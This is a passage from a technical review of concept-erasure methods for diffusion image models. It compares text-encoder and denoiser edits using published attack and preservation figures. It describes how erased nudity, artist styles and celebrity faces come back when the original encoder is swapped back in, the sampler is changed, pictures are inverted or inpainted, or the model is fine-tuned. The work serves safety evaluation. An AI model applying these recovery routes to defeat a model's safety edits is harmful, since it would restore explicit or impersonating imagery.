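UCE solves nearly the same problem in the denoising network that Diff-QuickFix solves in the text encoder. Diff-QuickFix penalises any change to the matrix it edits, while UCE protects a list of concepts. UCE also has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

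The list of preserved concepts lets UCE erase many artists at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. After 100 erasures, FID on everyday captions was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. After 500, FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell to 21.06, so the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions.

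UCE removes nudity better than one might expect from an edit that changes only how the U-Net processes text. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Bui, 2025) reports that, at a NudeNet threshold of 0.5, 3.42% of I2P pictures contained nudity after UCE and 2.36% after ESD. The ESD figure matches the one for ESD-u in the table above. At a threshold of 0.7, UCE did slightly better than ESD, with 0.68% compared with 0.74%.

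### How a projection edit can imitate an encoder edit

Take a text embedding with two numbers instead of 768. Let "Van Gogh" be (1, 0) and "art" be (0, 1), and let one of the U-Net's projections be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The unedited model reads "Van Gogh" as *W*(1, 0) = (2, 0). One way to erase the style is to edit the text encoder so that it outputs (0, 1) for "Van Gogh". The projection then returns

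$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Another way is to leave the encoder alone, so that it still outputs (1, 0), and replace *W* with a new matrix *W′*:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The rest of the U-Net receives (0, 3) in both cases, so it processes them the same way. The new matrix still turns "art" into (0, 3). UCE computes exactly this matrix when "Van Gogh" is the concept to erase and "art" is both the anchor and the only preserved concept.

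The equivalence holds for the full-sized model too. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write UCE's solution in a form that makes this visible. Without their weighting terms, it is

$$W'=WA,\qquad A=\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^T+\sum_j c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^T+\sum_j c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The factor *A* depends only on text embeddings. All 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1 receive the same text embedding, so *A* is the same for all 32 key and value projections. Multiplying the encoder's output by *A* and leaving the U-Net unchanged would therefore produce exactly the same pictures as UCE.

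Neither kind of edit can fully imitate the other. An encoder edit can affect a word differently depending on its context, which no single matrix can reproduce for every prompt. The encoder sends the same embedding to the whole U-Net, so editing it cannot reproduce a change to only some layers, such as the one Basu, Rezaei and colleagues made in the layers located with LocoGen.

A successful projection edit shows that the U-Net no longer connects the concept's name with its picture. It does not show that the denoiser stored the picture, because a change to the encoder could have broken the same connection. In the example, the edit did not change the layers after the projection, so if they could turn (2, 0) into swirling brushwork before the edit, they still can.

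The two edits have different results when someone puts the original encoder back. The encoder edit left *W* unchanged, so "Van Gogh" becomes (2, 0) again and the style returns. Restoring the encoder doesn't undo the projection edit, which never changed the encoder, so "Van Gogh" still becomes (0, 3). No embedding can produce (2, 0) through *W′*, because the top row of *W′* contains only zeros. Real edits are less absolute, since they cover a few directions out of 768 and usually include a term that keeps the matrix close to the old one.

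Bui rejects encoder edits because a user can swap the edited encoder for the original. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* makes the same objection to AdvUnlearn. But for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original U-Net is just as easy to download as the original encoder, and putting it back undoes any U-Net edit. The objection is stronger when a developer edits a new model before its first release, because the unedited U-Net never becomes public, while the encoder is often a standard one that anyone can get.

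### SPACE: sparse projections for a larger model

UCE works less well on SDXL, where the key and value projections have 340 million weights instead of 19 million. When Novello and Tonello used it to erase Van Gogh there, CLIP still recognised the style in 86% of the pictures. They suspect that UCE spreads tiny changes over these large matrices without removing the concept from any of them. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the size of every weight to a version of UCE's objective, which they call $\mathcal{L}$:

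$$\min_{W'}\;\mathcal{L}(W')+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w'_{ij}|$$

This kind of penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. The problem no longer has a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It adjusts the matrix to lower $\mathcal{L}$, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The whole process takes less than 15 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than two minutes for SDXL. In SDXL it leaves 80–90% of the weights at zero, and the edited projections take up 188 megabytes instead of 630.

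The table gives results for erasing nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the strongest setting of SPACE, and Van Gogh's style on SDXL. The nudity rows show the share of pictures with nudity, and the style rows show the share in which CLIP recognised the artist.

| Test | Original model | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 142 prompts from I2P | 66.9% | 39.4% | 2.8% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 98.2% | 65.3% | 24.5% |
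| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 71.6% | 61.9% | 6.3% |
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Picasso (kept) | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Warhol (kept) | 98% | 96% | 74% |

On SDXL, SPACE cut the number of I2P pictures with nudity from 61 to 16, while UCE cut it to 37. Part of that difference may come from the wording each method used. SPACE redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE kept the plain target "nudity" because the more specific wording made UCE's results worse.

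The style results are much weaker. Erasing Van Gogh harmed Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's own, though Novello and Tonello describe the results as the best trade-off between erasing and preserving. The penalty applies to all the weights, so it can also remove ones that other styles need. The damage is hard to predict, since erasing Monet along with Van Gogh left Picasso at 92%.

The SPACE paper tested whether sparsity causes the stronger erasure. With the sparsity penalty set to zero, 1,000 repetitions produced pictures much like UCE's. Giving more weight to the erasure term in UCE's own objective ruined the pictures before it removed the style. However, setting most of a matrix's weights to zero changes how it processes all text, so SPACE's success provides little evidence about which weights had carried Van Gogh's style.

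### Adding pictures to the prompts

ESD and UCE both use text to define the concept to be erased. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, argue that a single word covers too little of a concept. After other methods had erased "gun", the prompt "A futuristic plasma rifle" still produced weapon-like shapes. ESD also trains on latents from the U-Net it is editing, so it has fewer guns to learn from as the U-Net stops producing them.

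TICoE keeps ESD's loss but changes both the text and image inputs to the U-Net. For the text, a language model writes varied prompts for the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". Each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the average always lies between the prompts' embeddings. For the image, the unedited model makes 200 pictures of the concept, and each training step turns one of them into a noisy latent. A small transformer processes the latent at three sizes and adds its output to the U-Net's input. The aim is to help the U-Net distinguish the concept from shapes and settings that tend to appear with it.

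These are the results for "gun" on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of figures give the share of ordinary prompts, and of two kinds of adversarial prompts, that still produced a gun. "Cameras kept" is the share of camera prompts that still produced a camera, which was 92.54% for the original model. The times come from a separate run in which all the methods used the same set of prompts.

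| Method | Ordinary | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Cameras kept | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 47% | 68.25% | 44 |
| UCE | 8% | 36% | 8% | 87.30% | 2 |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10% | 15% | 39.68% | 121 |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 4% | 92.06% | 52 |

Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures, removed guns more thoroughly than the text-only methods, but it removed more than half of the cameras too. Li and colleagues attribute this to visual overlap, since a method that learns from pictures of guns may also learn to avoid similar shapes and poses.

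The varied text seems to contribute more to TICoE's robustness than the image processing does, despite the emphasis on pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 16% of the time without the image processing at several sizes, and 38% of the time without the mixture of prompts. The 2% success rate also looks fragile, since it rose to 12% with a set of 20 prompts and to 20% with 40, and there is no obvious reason why a few more or fewer prompts should matter so much.

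Using more varied prompts isn't enough by itself, though. When UCE used the same prompts as TICoE, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 36% to 20%, but UCE scored only 39.68% on keeping related objects.

### What a denoiser edit costs

The main argument for changing the denoiser is that it forms the image however the prompt is worded. The edit can also still work if the text encoder is replaced, which matters to anyone who releases a model's weights.

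However, the relevant weights are hard to find. Causal tracing found that the layers that help produce a concept are spread throughout the U-Net, so methods such as ESD-u train most of the network and rely on the loss to determine which weights change, which is slow. The adversarial preservation method, which fine-tunes the U-Net, takes up to an hour on a high-end GPU for an object or style and up to six hours for nudity, because nudity involves the layers outside cross-attention. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts together, but it trains a separate small add-on for each, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says requires a lot of computation.

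Damage to other concepts is the more serious problem, and fast projection edits such as UCE also cause it. Bui erased five kinds of object and tested five others. The original model produced a recognisable picture of the others 78.0% of the time. This fell to 41.2% after ESD and 23.4% after UCE. Adding the five tested objects to UCE's list of concepts to preserve raised its average to 62.1%, though results varied widely between runs. UCE's precision depends heavily on someone predicting which concepts the edit might damage.

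Bui found that erasing a concept mainly harms related concepts. Erasing "garbage truck" affected "bus" but hardly changed neutral phrases such as "a photo", so protecting neutral phrases achieves little. Bui's later method searches during training for a related concept that the edit would harm, and protects that concept while redirecting the erased one to it. It kept 73.6% of the other objects recognisable while removing the erased ones from 98.1% of pictures. Most of the damage in this test was therefore avoidable, even though the method changes the same network.

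Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, a recent projection edit, try to rule out the damage mathematically. In the worked example, the change to the matrix is

$$W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this change by the embedding of "art", (0, 1), gives zero, so the edit doesn't affect "art". HOSE imposes nearly the same condition for many preserved concepts at once. It finds the directions in which their embeddings have almost no component and changes the matrix only along those. HOSE varies the strictness of this condition from layer to layer, because the early layers handle textures and edges that many concepts share.

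HOSE reduced harmful content by 80% compared with the unedited model, with some loss of image quality. The condition works perfectly only if the embeddings of harmful and harmless concepts point in separate directions. The embeddings of "nude" and "woman" presumably overlap, and HOSE must then either leave the shared part alone or accept some damage. The text encoder produces this overlap, so it can limit even an edit that changes only the denoiser.

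## Swapping parts to find what remains

An *encoder swap* runs a denoiser with a different text encoder from the one it came with. This can help show whether an edited model has lost a concept or only the link between the concept and its name. The swap requires no training and no search for unusual prompts. But text still guides the denoiser, so researchers have added tests that start from pictures or train the edited model further.

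### The four combinations

A complete swap test compares four models, one for each pairing of an original or erased encoder with an original or erased denoiser. Researchers give all four the same prompts and count how often the concept appears.

| | Original denoiser | Erased denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | the unedited model | effect of the denoiser edit alone |
| Erased encoder | effect of the encoder edit alone | effect of both edits together |

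Suppose a developer has edited both networks and the concept has disappeared. Restoring the original encoder tests the denoiser edit. If the concept returns in full, the denoiser edit does nothing by itself, and the denoiser can still produce the concept from ordinary text embeddings. If the concept does not return, the denoiser edit works alone. The denoiser may still be able to produce the concept, though, since a projection edit such as UCE can block the concept's name without changing the layers that form the image. Restoring the original denoiser tests the encoder edit. If the concept then returns, the edited encoder still passes on enough information for an unedited denoiser to produce it.

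When a developer has changed only the encoder, nobody needs to run the experiment. Let τ₀ and ε₀ be the original encoder and denoiser, and τ′ the erased encoder. The swap turns one pair into another:

$$(\tau',\,\epsilon_0)\;\rightarrow\;(\tau_0,\,\epsilon_0)$$

Diff-QuickFix, HiRM, AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA erase concepts by editing only the text encoder. Replacing the edited encoder with the original therefore restores the original model exactly. With the same prompt, starting noise and settings, it produces the same pictures as before the erasure, however well the method resisted adversarial prompts.

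The swap therefore proves that the denoiser retained the ability to generate the concept, but not that the encoder held nothing, because the original encoder brings back whatever the erased one had lost. Likewise, when only the denoiser has been edited, putting the original denoiser back restores the concept in full, but this doesn't show that the denoiser had held nothing.

The objection that Bui raises to encoder edits, that a user can simply put the original encoder back, rests on this swap. The example in the 2025 slides trains the encoder's weights φ′ so that "nudity" gets the same embedding as "a person":

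$$\min_{\phi'}\;\|\tau_{\phi'}(c_e)-\tau_{\phi'}(c_t)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\phi'-\phi\|_2^2$$

Here $c_e$ is "nudity", $c_t$ is "a person", φ is the original weights, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from them. Bui recommends fine-tuning the U-Net instead, and also rejects filters that check finished pictures, since users of an open model can bypass them. Bui offers no measurement, but the claim that the swap restores the concept doesn't need one. However, the objection is about how long an erasure lasts once someone has the model's files, and it doesn't show which network stored the concept.

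### Nudity in FLUX.1 with both networks edited

The swap becomes informative when the denoiser has changed too. Lee and colleagues measured all four combinations for nudity in FLUX.1, although their aim was to show that HiRM can strengthen other defences. They replaced the model's CLIP encoder with one from which HiRM-R had erased nudity, and combined it with denoisers edited by three other methods: ESD; CA, which fine-tunes the denoiser to redirect a concept to a more general anchor; and EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX.

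The table shows attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell's set of 16-token prompts. The last column gives the expected rate if the two edits worked independently.

| Denoiser | Original encoder | HiRM-R encoder | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.42% | 37.89% | – |
| ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 17.6% |
| CA | 11.58% | 3.16% | 5.0% |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 12.6% |

Reading a row from right to left shows the effect of restoring the original encoder. With ESD's denoiser, this raises the rate from 12.63% to 41.05%, so the encoder edit had been blocking many of the attacks. The rate is still far below the unedited model's 88.42%, so ESD's edit also gives some protection by itself. Restoring the original denoiser and keeping the erased encoder gives 37.89%, so the two edits are about equally effective. CA's denoiser edit is much more effective than the encoder edit,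 since the rate rises only to 11.58% when the original encoder is restored.

If the two edits blocked the same prompts, combining them would be no better than using the stronger one. If they worked independently, each would let through the same share of attacks whether or not the other was present. HiRM-R lets through 43% as many attacks as the unedited model does, and ESD lets through 46%, so the combined rate should be

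$$88.42\%\times\frac{37.89}{88.42}\times\frac{41.05}{88.42}\approx 17.6\%$$

The measured rate was lower in all three rows than it would be if the methods worked independently, and Lee and colleagues describe the effect as synergistic. However, the percentages all fit a set of about 95 prompts. If the set was that size, nudity got through ESD and HiRM-R together on 12 prompts, compared with about 17 expected under independence, and through CA and HiRM-R on three, compared with about five. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The difference for EraseAnything, three prompts compared with 12, is less likely to be due to chance.

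Ring-A-Bell's sets of 38-token and 77-token prompts show the same pattern, but the larger MMA-Diffusion set does not. On that set, the rates expected under independence were 2.7% for ESD, 1.2% for CA and 2.5% for EraseAnything, and the measured rates were 3.3%, 4.4% and 2.5%. Adding the erased encoder made CA slightly worse than CA alone, which let through 3.2%. This too could be chance. It could also be that CA's denoiser was trained to avoid nudity with the original encoder's embeddings, and that some of the erased encoder's embeddings fall outside what that training covered.

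Even a real synergy would not show that the two networks store different parts of the concept. The detector counts a picture as nude if its confidence exceeds 0.45. Two edits that each make nudity somewhat less explicit could together push many pictures below that threshold, although neither does so alone. General damage is a less likely explanation, because adding the erased encoder lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions by at most 0.001.

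The encoder figures also come from a partial edit. HiRM-R left FLUX.1's T5 encoder unchanged, so information about nudity could still reach the denoiser through it.

Lee and colleagues also combined edits aimed at different concepts. They used SPEED, another denoiser method, to erase 50 celebrities from the U-Net and HiRM-S to erase nudity from the text encoder, then paired the two edited parts. Recognition of the erased celebrities barely changed (3.64%, compared with 3.46% for SPEED alone), and the model still resisted nudity prompts. But the share of correct pictures of celebrities it was meant to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. The comparison doesn't include the nudity-erased encoder with the original U-Net, so it is unclear whether the encoder edit alone causes this drop.

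### Moving an erased encoder to other denoisers

An erased encoder can also be used in a model it wasn't trained with. Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn's encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then plugged it into three other models without further training. Two of them, DreamShaper and Protogen, are community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity.

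| Denoiser | Its own encoder | AdvUnlearn's encoder | New rate as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 17% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 52% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 68% |

The encoder protected Stable Diffusion 1.5 as well as it protected the model it was trained with, but it stopped only about a third of the successful attacks on DreamShaper. If AdvUnlearn had removed all information about nudity from the text embedding, the choice of denoiser should have mattered much less. Some denoisers might still produce nudity unprompted, but none could respond to a request missing from the embedding. The results suggest that a search can still find prompts whose embeddings carry enough of the concept for some denoisers to depict it, but too little for others.

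Zhang and colleagues link the strength of the transfer to a model's similarity to Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn's training may explain why. Its loss depends on the noise predictions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, so training moves embeddings to places where that U-Net doesn't produce nudity. Version 1.5 has the same architecture and much of the same training history, so it probably responds to those embeddings similarly. Fine-tuning may have changed how the other two models respond.

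DreamShaper and Protogen may produce nudity more readily, but attacks on these models with their own encoders succeeded slightly less often than attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is evidence against that explanation. Another possibility is that the parts fit together poorly, if the developers fine-tuned the encoders along with the U-Nets. FID gives this some support, because it rose by 4.4 points in DreamShaper and 3.8 in Protogen, compared with 2.4 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, CLIP scores fell slightly more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 than in the other two, which is evidence against a poor fit.

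HiRM's training doesn't use a U-Net, but its protection still weakened when Lee and colleagues moved it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1. HiRM-R reduced the success rate of the 16-token prompts from 95.79% to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in FLUX.1 the rate was still 37.89%. On the ordinary I2P prompts, it cut the nudity rate from 17.80% to 0.96% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 4.49% to 3.23% in FLUX.1. Factors other than training against a particular U-Net can therefore limit transfer, although this was a harder test than AdvUnlearn faced because FLUX.1's T5 encoder was unedited.

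Diff-QuickFix lost even more of its effect in FLUX.1, where its rate on the 16-token prompts was 57.89%, compared with 6.32% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both methods transferred better to a U-Net that differed only by a small add-on for making pictures more attractive. In the published examples, HiRM-R's encoder removed a dog from a park but kept the trees in the background, and prompts for cats and lakes still worked.

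### Completing a half-finished picture

All these swaps use text, which has to pass through whichever encoder is in place, as do the word vectors that CCE learns from pictures. Lu and colleagues instead gave the denoiser visual help, to distinguish two ways an erasure could work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model steers away from a concept it can still produce. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely regardless of the guidance. All the erasure methods they tested change the denoiser.

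One test was inpainting, in which the model fills in a masked area of a real picture. After an edit by a method called Task Vector, the model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, even though learned word vectors had recovered erased concepts in only 6.2% of cases. The classifier scores for inpainting are less useful, because the classifier looked at the whole picture, including the unmasked part. It recognised the concept in 77.7% of pictures from the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% after the various edits. CLIP scores for the masked area alone fell from 29.5 to between 22.7 and 26.9, so the edited models filled it less well.

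In another test, Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, then gave the unfinished picture to the edited model to complete. They also tried adding extra noise after every step, so that the process explores a wider range of images and has more chances to produce the concept. They repeated the noise test at several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept.

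The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and unrelated concepts that the model should have kept. *Gradient ascent* here means raising the denoiser's error on the concept. Lee and colleagues later added the row for HiRM-S, which changes only the text encoder.

| Method | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
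| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | – | – |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| HiRM-S | 9.4% | – | 7.0% | 81.1% |

With ordinary prompts, the concept appeared in less than 5% of pictures after every denoiser edit. Five denoising steps, a tenth of the process, brought it back in 42.7% of pictures for UCE and 32.5% for ESD-u. The picture is still mostly noise at that point, so these denoisers must have supplied much of the detail themselves. ESD-u, which trains the layers that form the image, suppressed the concept better than UCE and ESD-x, especially after ten steps. STEREO and gradient ascent mostly kept the concept from returning, but they also damaged unrelated concepts the most.

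Much of the effect of extra noise comes from having any randomness at all. With a deterministic sampler, the erased concepts appeared close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise, they appeared 13.0% of the time for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. A user could therefore bring back an erased concept accidentally by changing the sampler, which is a common setting.

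The HiRM-S row changes how to interpret the rest of the table. HiRM-S leaves the U-Net untouched, so this U-Net can certainly still produce every erased concept. Yet it completed only 9.4% of the unfinished pictures as the erased concept, far fewer than the U-Nets edited by UCE or ESD. This must be because the edited encoder's embedding steers the picture towards something else during the remaining 45 steps. Restoring the original encoder would return the rate to that of the unedited model, but it would not change the rates for the denoiser methods, because those models already use the original encoder.

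A high rate in the completion test is therefore good evidence that the denoiser retains the concept, but a low rate is poor evidence that the concept is gone. HiRM-S is purely avoidance by Lu and colleagues' definitions, but in this test it looks more like destruction. The case that gradient ascent really removes the concept depends on other evidence. Even a learned word vector recovered the concept in only 0.6% of cases, and the damage to unrelated concepts suggests a deep change to the denoiser.

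### Working backwards from a picture

A more extreme test also supplies the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues took real pictures of an erased concept and ran the denoising process backwards on them through the edited model. This technique, called *inversion*, gives a starting noise, or *seed*, from which the same model should be able to rebuild the picture.

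It is not enough for a suitable seed to exist, because a model might rebuild a picture only from a seed that would practically never come up. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how likely each seed was under the normal distribution from which the model usually draws its noise. They compared a set *E* of pictures of the erased concept with a reference set *R* of everyday pictures:

$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}(L_E,\,L_N)}{\text{EMD}(L_R,\,L_N)}$$

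$L_E$ and $L_R$ are the distributions of negative log-likelihoods for the two sets of seeds, and $L_N$ is the distribution for random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match another. A score of 1 means that the seeds for erased pictures are as close to random noise as the seeds for everyday pictures are. Successful erasure should give a high score, and the paper's example of two clearly separated distributions scores 43.

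The researchers tested nine methods on up to six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh and churches, and in every case found likely seeds that rebuilt the pictures well. Many scores were close to that of the unedited model, and some were below 1. The highest score for any real erasure was 2.49, for ESD applied to parachutes. Reconstructions of churches and Van Gogh's paintings were less exact than those of nudity and parachutes, which the researchers attribute to fine detail such as bricks and brushstrokes.

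For each of five pictures per concept, they also started the search from at least ten unrelated photographs. The resulting seeds lay far apart but rebuilt nearly the same picture, so an erasure that blocked one seed would leave the others.

A seed computed from a picture, like the inverted noise in *M-ErasureBench*, contains a lot of information about that picture. A strong enough inversion might therefore rebuild anything, whether or not the model has any knowledge of the subject. To check this, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model rebuilt the shuffled picture poorly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels compared with the 25 or so that they count as high quality, and its seed was less likely. Because the shuffled picture differs from any natural photograph, this shows only that the model is better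 at rebuilding natural pictures. A model never trained on pictures of churches might also rebuild one from its general knowledge of walls, windows and sky. The researchers accept this, because they count an image as remembered if the model can generate it, whether from memory or by generalising.

Of the nine methods, only AdvUnlearn changes just the text encoder. It leaves the original U-Net in place, so the inversion was expected to succeed against it. More surprisingly, the results for the denoiser edits were not clearly different. The inversion used captions for guidance, and these passed through the edited encoder, but the resulting embeddings did not stop the U-Net from rebuilding the pictures.

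### Training the edited model further

People who download a model often fine-tune it, usually for reasons unrelated to the erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasures survive this. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a particular dog using DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a new subject. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a gun before and after fine-tuning.

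| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Pictures of a dog contain no information about guns, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught these models what a gun looks like. The ability that returned must already have been in the models. Although the recovery was only partial, the experiment is some of the clearest evidence that denoiser edits leave the ability in place. At least one measure improved, as the success rate of P4D's adversarial prompts against ESD fell from 47% to 24%.

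Li and colleagues built their own method, SHACE, on TICoE. They found that some of the U-Net's attention heads hardly change during fine-tuning. After an erasure and further fine-tuning, the outputs of these heads were also closer to the original model's than those of other heads. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged during the erasure and edits the rest of the network.

Their own comparison only partly supports this explanation. With no heads protected, fine-tuning on the dog raised the rate for ordinary prompts from zero to 34%. But protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 *least* stable ones, kept the rate at 4%, slightly below SHACE's 6%. Choosing the stable heads helped more clearly against UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 16% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones. Most of that difference existed before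 fine-tuning, though, so choosing stable heads made the erasure stronger more than it made it last longer.

Training on the erased concept itself brings back much more. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested ESD and UCE on ten objects, which a classifier recognised in 74.9% of the original model's pictures. ESD lowered this rate to 0.5%, and brief further training raised it to 47.0% or 76.7%, depending on the kind of training. UCE lowered it to 11.2%, and further training raised it to 48.8% or 58.3%. The results varied widely between objects. After UCE, the model still produced recognisable golf balls 68.5% of the time, and one kind of training lowered this to 15.0%.

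Liu and Zhang conclude that the two methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The quick recovery makes this plausible, but the training also supplied information about the objects, so some of what came back may have been newly learned. To distinguish recovery from new learning, researchers would have to give the same training to a model that had never seen the objects and compare how quickly it learned them with how quickly the original model recovered them.

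Liu and Zhang tested only denoiser methods, and so did Li and colleagues in their main comparison. An encoder-only edit leaves the U-Net unchanged, so fine-tuning the U-Net carries a different risk. If the erased encoder stays fixed during fine-tuning, the U-Net could start to produce the concept from embeddings that used to be harmless. The closest evidence comes from DreamShaper and Protogen, although their developers fine-tuned them before they were paired with the erased encoder. With AdvUnlearn's encoder, attacks on these two models succeeded two to three times as often as attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

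## Styles, identities and nudity compared

Most of the swap tests concerned nudity, which may behave differently from a style or a face. Users normally have to type a name to get Van Gogh's style or a celebrity's face, but nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. If a name controls a concept, a small change to how the text encoder handles that name should keep the concept out of ordinary use. If the concept also appears without its name, an encoder edit has to cover many more prompts, including some that should still work as before.

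This prediction concerns causal role and editability, not the U-Net's retained ability.

### Artists and objects

Zhang and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase one style, four objects and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in separate runs. The table shows how often attacks brought each concept back after AdvUnlearn and after ESD, which changes the U-Net. The last column gives the CLIP score on everyday captions after AdvUnlearn; the unedited model scored 0.311.

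| Concept | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, CCE | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 2% | 28% | 0.308 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 36% | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 48% | 0.306 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 24% | 0.307 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 44% | 0.305 |
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 39.44% | 0.290 |

Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn suppressed the style and the objects more reliably than nudity, and with less damage to ordinary pictures. Both results fit the prediction. The gap between AdvUnlearn and ESD is weaker evidence about the two networks, because ESD has no adversarial training. ScissorHands, another method that edits the denoiser, also reached 6% for churches, but it raised FID from 16.70 to 68.02.

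Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on Van Gogh and on Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist. They trained the encoder on 20 prompts per artist, each with five anchors, and used LPIPS to measure how much the pictures changed. A good edit changes pictures in the erased style a lot and those in other styles very little.

| Method | Network changed | Van Gogh erased: his style | Van Gogh erased: other artists | McKernan erased: her style | McKernan erased: other artists |
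|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | text encoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| DES | text encoder | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| ESD | U-Net | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| UCE | U-Net | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GLoCE | U-Net | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

TEA changed the Van Gogh pictures as much as any other method, and it affected other artists' pictures less than ESD and AdvUnlearn did. But its effect on other artists was about half as large as its effect on the erased artist. For McKernan, GLoCE produced nearly the same change as TEA and barely changed other artists' pictures. A distinctive name therefore makes a style easy to change through the encoder without making the edit precise. LPIPS registers any change in a picture, so a score of 0.40 doesn't prove that the brushwork has gone.

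### Celebrities

Farashah and colleagues also erased one, five and ten celebrities at a time. For each setting, they generated 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 pictures of 100 others, then used a face classifier to identify the person in each picture.

After TEA, the classifier recognised the erased celebrities less than 1% of the time in all three settings. It recognised the other 100 celebrities in 89.7% of pictures when TEA had erased one person, almost the same as for the unedited model (89.8%), but in only 82.6% when TEA had erased ten.

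GLoCE gives each erased person a separate module in the denoiser and adjusts it to stay inactive for similar people. This kept recognition of the other celebrities close to its original level. However, when five or ten people were erased, the classifier still recognised them in 5.2% of their pictures (13 of 250). GLoCE did slightly better in those two settings on a score that combines erasure and preservation.

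A picture without a face counts as unrecognised, so a method can score well by failing to draw faces. ESD produced a detectable face in only 66.0% to 73.6% of pictures of the erased celebrities, compared with at least 96.8% for TEA and more than 98% for GLoCE. TEA and GLoCE evidently replaced the celebrity's face with a different one.

The two networks differed more clearly under prompt attacks and, as with nudity, encoder edits resisted them better than denoiser edits. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered a face in 4% of cases for TEA and 6% for AdvUnlearn and DES, which edit the encoder, compared with 38% for GLoCE, 76% for UCE and 92% for ESD, which edit the denoiser. Each rate comes from only 50 pictures, so the three encoder methods are practically tied, but the gap between them and the denoiser methods is too large to be chance.

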